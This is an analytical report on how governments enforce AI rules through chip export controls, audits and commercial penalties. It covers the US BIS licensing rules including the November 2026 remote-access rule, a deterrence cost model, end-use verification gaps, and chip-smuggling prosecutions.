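# Export controls, audits and commercial penalties as tools for enforcing AI rules, and their limits against those who build their own systems

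## How governments use trade, inspection and penalties to enforce AI rules

Governments can restrict artificial intelligence by requiring developers to report large training runs, capping the computing power used to train a single model, banning particular uses, or deciding who may own the most advanced chips. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that generate sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Caps on training remain a proposal, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) develops in some detail.

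Some developers would follow such rules without the threat of penalties, and the record of voluntary commitments suggests roughly how many. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023. Nine earned the point for sharing information with other companies, and only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven do not build frontier models, so that commitment fitted them poorly. Competition also weakens voluntary commitments. Companies can revise their own whenever they like, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. Without enforcement, a rule restrains only the developers who choose to follow it. Al Ramiah and colleagues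 go further and write that "Governance without enforcement is ignored", which overstates the case, since five companies did report their evaluations.

### Compute, training and model weights

Many of these rules refer to compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, which usually comes from specialised chips in data centres. During training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Running the finished model, known as inference, requires far fewer chips per copy, although a company serving millions of users still needs a great many. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

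A government that wants to stop a model from spreading has many more ways to do so before and during training than after a copy has left the developer's control. A large training run needs scarce hardware in a big building that uses a lot of power, while the weights it produces are a file.

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about twice that number, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. A 2023 US executive order set up similar reporting duties, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

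Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for regulating compute instead of data or algorithms. Large training runs draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and anyone with access to the records can count the operations. The last reason is weaker in practice because, Ansari found, the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical way to check them.

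### What each tool acts on

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Export controls can limit AI development by restricting inputs such as chips, since a developer that cannot get chips cannot train a large model, whatever its intentions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. The rules still apply when a buyer in one foreign country resells a US chip to a buyer in another, and the "foreign direct product rule" extends them to certain chips that foreign factories make with US technology. In November 2026, BIS extended the controls further by requiring licences for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies,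 as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

A compliance audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation did what a rule or its own commitments require. A developer knows what data it used and how it trained its model. The regulator usually does not, yet *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that the regulator bears the burden of proving a breach. An inspector who can only put questions to a model and read the answers sees just a sample of its behaviour, and a model that fails one set of questions may pass another. Access to documents, weights and staff reduces this problem. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has had the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models and order corrections. An audit makes a violation more likely to be found, but it does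 little to punish the violator, so a separate penalty is needed.

The penalty for breaking AI rules is usually commercial, meaning that a government imposes it through money or trade: a fine, exclusion from a market, a tariff or a denial of supplies. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can fine a model's provider and restrict the model's access to the European market. These powers also cover foreign companies if they supply the EU market or if organisations in the EU use what their systems produce. Because commercial penalties act on incentives, their reach in practice depends on what a company has to lose in the EU. The Commission has very little leverage over a developer with no European customers or assets.

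Governments also penalise whole countries, and sometimes impose secondary sanctions on third parties that trade with them. Export controls and commercial penalties overlap here. A government ordinarily uses export controls to refuse chip licences when the buyer might misuse the chips, but it can use the same legal power to penalise a country by threatening to refuse licences unless that country's government changes some policy.

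### The layers of AI supply

How much a refusal to sell hurts the buyer depends on who else could supply the same thing. An AI application sits at the end of a long supply chain. Equipment makers sell machines to factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Memory makers supply fast memory, packaging plants join it to the processor, and data-centre operators install the finished product. Developers then train models on it, and other businesses build applications on the models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making semiconductors can take more than a thousand steps.

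Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how few suppliers control each layer. The index is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with two equal sellers scores 5,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Layer | Share of the leading suppliers | Index |
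|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment (extreme-ultraviolet lithography) | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication of leading-edge logic chips | Taiwan, 92% | no figure |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% together | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators (the main AI chips) | one firm, 86% | no figure |
| Cloud data centres | three firms, 63% together | 1,410 |
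| Models, by usage | largest firm, 19% | about 1,150 |

The figures for models come from a single platform that routes users' requests, so they are a rough guide, but the overall pattern is clear enough. A government that tried to control AI models would have to deal with many developers, a large share of them in China, whereas control of lithography would involve one Dutch company. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the controlled dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three, and these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An export control on advanced chips therefore depends on the cooperation of only those few governments.

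Akimitsu's point about prices helps explain why governments withhold these goods instead of taxing them. When the price of an input rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a mineral makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1%, which the chipmaker pays, but without the mineral the chipmaker can't make the chip at all. China has this kind of leverage because it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which some chips require. It put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

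Few actors escape this dependence entirely. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips for their own data centres, so they depend somewhat less on outside chip designers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that they still rely on Asian factories for fabrication and memory, and that those factories rely on foreign machines and materials.

### When complying is cheaper than violating

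The standard approach to enforcement comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from the alternatives. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) calculated that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a certain loss of $100.

For AI rules the penalty has two parts, because a violator may lose supplies or markets as well as money. An actor complies when

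C < p(F + A)

where C is the cost of complying, p the chance of being caught and punished, F the penalty and A the value of the access lost. C can vary enormously. For a reporting duty it is mostly paperwork and legal advice. For a cap on training it includes all the profit, or military advantage, that the developer expected from the model it may not build.

In a hypothetical case, complying with a rule costs a company $50 million. If it violates the rule, it faces a 20% chance of a $100 million fine and the loss of foreign chips worth $300 million to it. The expected cost of violation is 0.2 × ($100 million + $300 million), or $80 million, so the company complies. If the company develops its own chips, losing the foreign ones costs it only the difference in value between them and the best substitute. Once its own chips replace half the value of the foreign ones, that loss is $150 million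 and the expected cost of violation is $50 million, the same as the cost of complying. Beyond that point, the company does better by breaking the rule. With full self-supply, only the fine remains, at an expected cost of $20 million. The government would then have to raise the chance of punishment above 50% or the fine above $250 million to make compliance the less costly choice again.

For a foreign state, or a company whose assets are all out of reach, the penalty F may also be close to zero. Better detection then does not help much, because the expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by F, which stays close to zero even if detection is certain.

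Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, reach the same result for threats between countries. In their example, threatening to withhold ASML's lithography machines from China works only while China cannot buy or build close substitutes. A small loss of market share can sharply reduce this leverage. In a later essay, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a country controlling 95% of an input leaves its target almost no choice, whereas at 85% the target has meaningful options. Their argument is mainly about financial services. With chips, quality matters as well as quantity, and a slower domestic chip, such as those Huawei designs, replaces only part of what the buyer has lost. Even partial substitutes weaken the threat, though, and the threat itself encourages firms to develop them. Clayton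 and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to US semiconductor controls by spending more on their own research and development.

Where the actor has no such escape, detection is often the weak point in enforcement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a nearly identical condition to an Indian data-protection law, with reputational damage replacing lost access. In its illustrative figures, the penalties are so large relative to the cost of complying that a 3% chance of a breach being discovered and punished is enough to meet the condition. The authority still needs staff to achieve that 3% chance. The EU's model-evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

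The condition overlooks that companies can do more than simply comply or violate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act may add as much as 17% to development costs, and a company facing that cost may arrange its business to meet the letter of the law while avoiding most of the burden. Penalties also need to increase with the seriousness of the violation. Stigler observed that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. A government that cut off all chip supplies after a minor reporting failure would likewise have nothing left to threaten if the developer went on to do something worse.

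### Denying goods in advance

A fine comes after a violation and depends on someone finding it, whereas licensing applies before the buyer gets access. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare licensing to payroll tax, which the employer withholds before the worker sees the money, and a fine to the collection of back taxes. When a government refuses a licence, the buyer has no access unless it evades the control, for example by smuggling. Detection still matters because it affects whether the evasion succeeds. The buyer will try if the chips are worth more to it than the smuggler's mark-up plus the expected punishment.

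Sellers do much of the enforcement, and they have their own compliance condition. They are large companies with assets governments can reach and export markets they want to keep, so F and A are both high for them. In the earnings calls that Clayton and colleagues studied, Western firms largely reported complying with US demands to sell less of certain technologies to China.

Denying access to chips in advance has a drawback as a way of getting a buyer to follow other rules, because the threat of losing access works only if complying would preserve it. A country that cannot buy advanced chips whatever it does may develop AI more slowly, but it has no reason to accept inspections or a limit on training in return. Belfield proposes creating that reason through an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states could import state-of-the-art chips once an international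 agency had certified their safeguards. Because stockpiled chips soon go out of date, a state that broke the terms would be worse off when it next needed to buy chips, unless it had learned to make comparable ones by then.

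## Export licences for chips, rented computing and model weights

Under BIS's Export Administration Regulations, whether a seller needs a US licence to export AI chips depends on what the item is, where it is going, who is buying it, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. Any one of these can trigger the requirement, so a sale to a friendly country may still need a licence because of the buyer's parent company. Since 19 November 2026, the regulations have also covered some chips that a restricted company rents in a data centre in another country.

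### One sale through the licensing system

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell 125 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The seller first classifies the goods using the codes BIS gives to each type of controlled item. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, while computers and circuit boards that contain them, including these servers, come under 4A090.

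Whether a chip comes under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, and multiplying the speed by the bit length roughly cancels out the difference. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,824, and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. Manufacturers sometimes advertise speeds twice as high by counting a shortcut that skips zeros, but the TPP calculation leaves this out.

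3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have a high "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). Without that second test, a buyer could get around the limit by wiring together many small chips, each with a TPP just below 4,800.

The seller then looks at the destination. These chips need an export licence if they are going to China, another country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), or a country in some further groups. Malaysia has been among these destinations since November 2026, so the order in this example needs a licence whoever the Malaysian operator's customers are. If the operator belonged to a US company, the seller could generally ship without a licence but would have to file reports.

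The seller also checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which controlled goods may not be sent without a licence. BIS added 143 organisations in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The list has traditionally applied only to the names and addresses on it, so a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the "Affiliates Rule", which extended each listing to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, it suspended the rule until 10 November 2026.

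A sale of advanced chips can require a licence because of who owns the buyer, even when nobody involved is on the list. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that a licence is required for a sale anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

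Finally, the seller has to consider what the buyer will use the servers for, since military uses and, now, some kinds of computer rental need a licence of their own. If any of the checks shows that a licence is required, the seller applies to BIS, which usually consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome then depends largely on whether the review policy is a "presumption of denial", which means BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to, or "case-by-case review", in which it starts with no assumption either way.

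### Foreign factories and the "knowledge" standard

The foreign direct product rule makes US law apply even though neither company in the example is American and the chips are made in Taiwan. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. The leading chip factories all use US equipment or design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. In January 2025 BIS extended the advanced-chip version of the rule to every destination (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025), and the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope.

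A case that BIS settled in June 2026 shows that US export controls can cover goods made abroad. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and automotive software in Germany, in plants whose major components derived from US technology. Miller & Chevalier reports that Bosch needed US licences for these products because it knew Huawei or its affiliates would use them. BIS found that Bosch's small US export-control team lacked the expertise to deal with the relevant rule when it first appeared in 2020.

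The rule's legal reach is much wider than its practical reach. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might violate US controls. That warning matters to a bank or cloud company with business in the United States, but much less to a Chinese company that buys Chinese chips for use in China.

Many of the requirements depend on what the exporter knows. In the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and BIS can infer it when a person deliberately avoids learning the facts. Without this rule, sellers would be safest not asking their customers any questions. The US software company Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design tools to a customer that was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. It also objected that Cadence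 kept exporting to an associated organisation after its lawyers had spotted the connection and begun dropping the customer. Cadence admitted to 61 violations.

The standard works best on companies that have compliance departments and keep records. An exporter that asked sensible questions and was told convincing lies has not broken the rule, even if the chips end up in a prohibited destination.

### Changes to the controls, 2022 to 2026

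The first controls on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, covered only chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which were almost as powerful as its leading chips but exchanged data more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for data exchange, added one for performance density, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. The bureau said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips.

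The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, its last month in office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into three tiers: close allies would have been exempt, licence applications for most other countries would have had a presumption of approval, and those for China and the other embargoed countries a presumption of denial. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Industry and several US partners protested, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

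That announcement left exporters unsure for a year whether the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another section of the regulations, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that the older one had remained in force, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, had needed a licence all along.

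*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, called this an admission that American companies may have sold "an untold number" of advanced chips to Chinese firms for over a year. The guidance also let companies keep using chips they had bought without a licence. FDD is right that the uncertainty created an opening for such sales, but its evidence of their scale is thin. FDD cites a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based, but plenty of other companies were building data centres there at the same time.

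Meanwhile the government had loosened its policy on direct sales to China. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer B200 exceeds them, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

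The conditions, which BIS published in the Federal Register, concern supply as well as security. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to US customers, and production for China may not use factory capacity that US buyers need. Every shipment must first be tested in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely. Applications to re-export such chips from a third country, or to sell them to Chinese-owned companies outside China, still face a presumption of denial.

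A more lenient review policy does not guarantee that any chips will be exported. On 24 February 2026, two months after President Trump decided to allow the sales, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The testimony covers only the first weeks of the policy, so it is weak evidence of how many chips the policy would eventually let through.

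### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. On this view, nothing was exported because the renter received only the results of calculations. But those results are what an AI developer needs, since a company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can download the weights and run them at home.

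*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), narrows this exemption by controlling the chips used for rented computing rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The D:5 group has more than 20 members, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but China is the only one with a large AI industry. The rule does not ban such rentals, because BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

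A significant volume is anything above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing by the TPP of an H100 gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

About 330 of the faster B200 chips are enough. This is a low limit, since the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. BIS had earlier chosen a higher one in the Diffusion Rule, which would have let any single recipient import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under an exception for amounts that do not present significant national security risks (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking*, 2025). The two limits are not directly comparable, because the Diffusion Rule's applied to yearly imports and this one applies to what a Chinese company can use at any one time.

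Together, 760 H100s perform roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second when they run at 40% of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, a fairly typical rate for a large training run. At that speed, they would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company that stays just under the limit can therefore train useful models and serve a fair number of customers, but it would struggle to train a competitive frontier model.

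A renter could try to get more computing by renting from several places at once. The rule deals with this partly by adding up the computing in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Five unconnected operators could presumably still rent out 700 H100s each. Training one model across five sites is slow and awkward, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Inference is much easier to divide, since each site can run its own copy of the finished model and answer a share of the requests. The limit will therefore probably restrict training more than inference.

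The rule also covers operators that change their business after the chips arrive. If an operator imports chips to serve Japanese customers and a year later starts renting most of them to a Chinese company, that change now needs its own licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export. Sellers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content, so the control still applies to a US chip built into a foreign-made server.

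Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". This threat is the main leverage over an operator that may have no US assets to fine, such as one in Indonesia. In the compliance condition, F is small for such an operator but A can be very large. Suppose it rents 760 H100s to a Chinese customer at $2 an hour each. If it has no licence, complying costs it at most about $13 million a year in lost revenue. An operator that expects to buy several hundred million dollars' worth of new Nvidia chips would be foolish to risk those purchases for $13 million, unless it thinks discovery is very unlikely. The threat is weaker against an operator that has already bought all the chips it wants.

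Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts people see on shopping sites and social media, are exempt on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know who its customer is and also what the customer is computing, which is harder to check.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Diversion means moving goods to a user, place or use that the licence or the law does not allow. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's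 remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says this reporting must be monthly. The exemption applies only to the destination requirement, so a US company still needs a licence if it rents too much computing to Chinese customers.

The two parts combine as follows.

| Buyer and location of the data centre | Use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| German company, Germany | Rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company | No |
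| German company, Germany | Rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| German company, Germany | Rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a recommender system | No |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | Any | Yes |
| US company, Malaysia | Serves only US customers | No, with reports |
| US company, Malaysia | Rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, anywhere outside the US | Any | Yes, as before |

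A smaller part of the rule concerns foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry cannot always tell what a design is for, and a customer may have reasons to describe a powerful AI chip as something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore tightened the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make. They must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or they can show otherwise in certain ways. Fewer of those ways are available when the designer is in a country that needs a licence.

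### Model weights

Chips are much easier to control than weights. The 760 H100s at the rental threshold fill 95 servers, which together weigh about twelve tonnes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection can send it abroad in a little over two hours, bypassing customs inspection. The sender also keeps the original, so an auditor would find nothing missing.

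Cutting off future supply does not work with weights either. Chips go out of date, but weights keep working indefinitely and can be copied without limit. An export control on weights has to prevent every leak, because after one leak it can never again restrict who has them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the Diffusion Rule) nevertheless included a control on model weights. It created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The control applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, ten times the EU's threshold. The 760 H100s in the earlier calculation would need more than ten years to train such a model. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so the control would have covered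 fewer models as open-weight models improved.

Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, but not to let foreigners use the model over the internet. BIS has long held that hosting software on a US server for foreign users is not an export if they cannot download it. Foreign users can query a hosted model without receiving its weights.

The November 2026 rule removed 4E091. This changed little in practice, because BIS had announced before developers had to comply that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. C was also low for the companies with the most advanced closed models, because 4E091 mostly forbade them to give away models they already had good commercial reasons to guard. A licence requirement would not have stopped someone from stealing the models either.

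The removal still matters in two ways. First, a US developer that wants to keep copies of its best model in data centres abroad, to serve customers there faster, no longer has to ask the government whether those sites are secure enough. The Diffusion Rule had tied weights to physical security more directly, because data-centre operators seeking its general authorisation to import chips would have had to meet baseline security standards from 15 January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Second, the classification would have covered weights produced abroad with controlled US chips. Without it, the United States controls the chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia but has no specific control on the model the company trains on them and takes home, so enforcement depends on stopping the training run in advance.

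### Objections and replies

The legal objection to the November rule concerns companies that relied on BIS's earlier position. The rule makes claims about the legal status of data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access before November 2026, and Morrison Foerster calls some of these claims "significant but contestable". At the time, BIS's published opinions of 2009 and 2014 put cloud computing outside the regulations. An operator that relied on those opinions to build a data centre has a fair complaint if the government now treats its past business as suspect. BIS replies that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy these chips anywhere in the world, and it makes little sense to let them rent what they cannot buy. That is a good argument for the rule from now on, but it doesn't show that the earlier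 rentals were illegal.

Some also complain about how the government made the rule. BIS issued it without prior notice or public comment, relying on a 2018 export-control law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Advance notice, however, would have given buyers time to stock up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to focus on the 12,000,000 threshold and the method for adding up linked data centres.

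China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's control of gallium and other materials gives that threat some weight. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, defended the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that it closed loopholes China had exploited "for years" and that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

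The H200 policy fits awkwardly with that. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to US customers, the volume cap would allow it to send up to 500,000 to China and Macau, more than 650 times the number that makes a rental significant. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, because both routes need a licence and the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Still, it is odd for the government to worry about 760 H200s in Malaysia while it considers allowing the sale of hundreds of thousands to buyers in China. It can cut off an operator in Malaysia that breaks the rules, but it has very little control over how chips are used once they are in China.

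The rule is milder than the Diffusion Rule in that most of the world no longer needs a licence, but it is worse for the five newly restricted countries in that it singles them out. A US cloud company can put a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. The US government justifies this by pointing out that it can hold a US parent company responsible if chips go missing, but the rule still puts a Malaysian company with a perfect record at a disadvantage.

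The size of the disadvantage depends on how quickly BIS processes the applications. Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS became slower on average during 2025 and the first half of 2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The new rule adds applications from five countries, some of which are building data centres quickly, and from operators elsewhere with large Chinese customers. A Malaysian company that waits six months for a licence may lose customers to an American competitor nearby.

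## Finding out where the chips went

When BIS grants a licence, it relies heavily on what the buyer and seller say about where the chips will go. Finding out whether they stay there requires checks after export, in person or remotely. These checks strongly affect the compliance condition's p, the chance of being caught and punished.

### End-use checks and their record

BIS's standard method is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to find out who has an exported item and what they use it for. BIS can do this before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, or after the goods arrive, in a check called a post-shipment verification. For a verification, BIS specialists use shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. The result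 is "favourable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer cannot complete the check, for instance because the buyer will not cooperate.

The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of the 9,349,553 exports to those destinations for verification, or about one in 14,600. The exports were goods of all kinds, not only AI chips. Since BIS concentrates on shipments that look risky, a large order of AI servers probably had a better chance of a visit. The audit did not cover shipments to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where BIS now considers the risk of diversion higher than normal.

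A visit adds little to p if nobody acts on what the officer finds, and BIS did not always follow up the few verifications it selected. It left 99 of the 642 open for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for that, or five if the result is unsatisfactory, and half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to put Chinese parties on its watch list in 13 cases and to open a preliminary investigation in five.

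BIS managers learned about the backlog from the inspector general's staff. Their software cannot send reminders about overdue verifications, so someone has to check the files one at a time. BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations that supervisors track each verification until it closes and report the open ones to the head of export enforcement.

BIS is also short of staff. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, it carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, and one officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. That officer's territory includes four of the five countries singled out in the November 2026 rule.

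### Estimates of smuggling and the Super Micro case

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, because a successful smuggler's paperwork looks like that of an ordinary sale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, according to Grunewald. If those were all H100s, that would be about 130 times the number that makes a rental significant under the November rule. The estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has also reportedly trained models on smuggled chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

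Prosecutions provide more detailed evidence, but only about schemes that investigators discover. In March, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to send servers with advanced US chips to China without the required licences. On 8 December, the department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case.

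Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and its customers, and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Liaw is still awaiting trial, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

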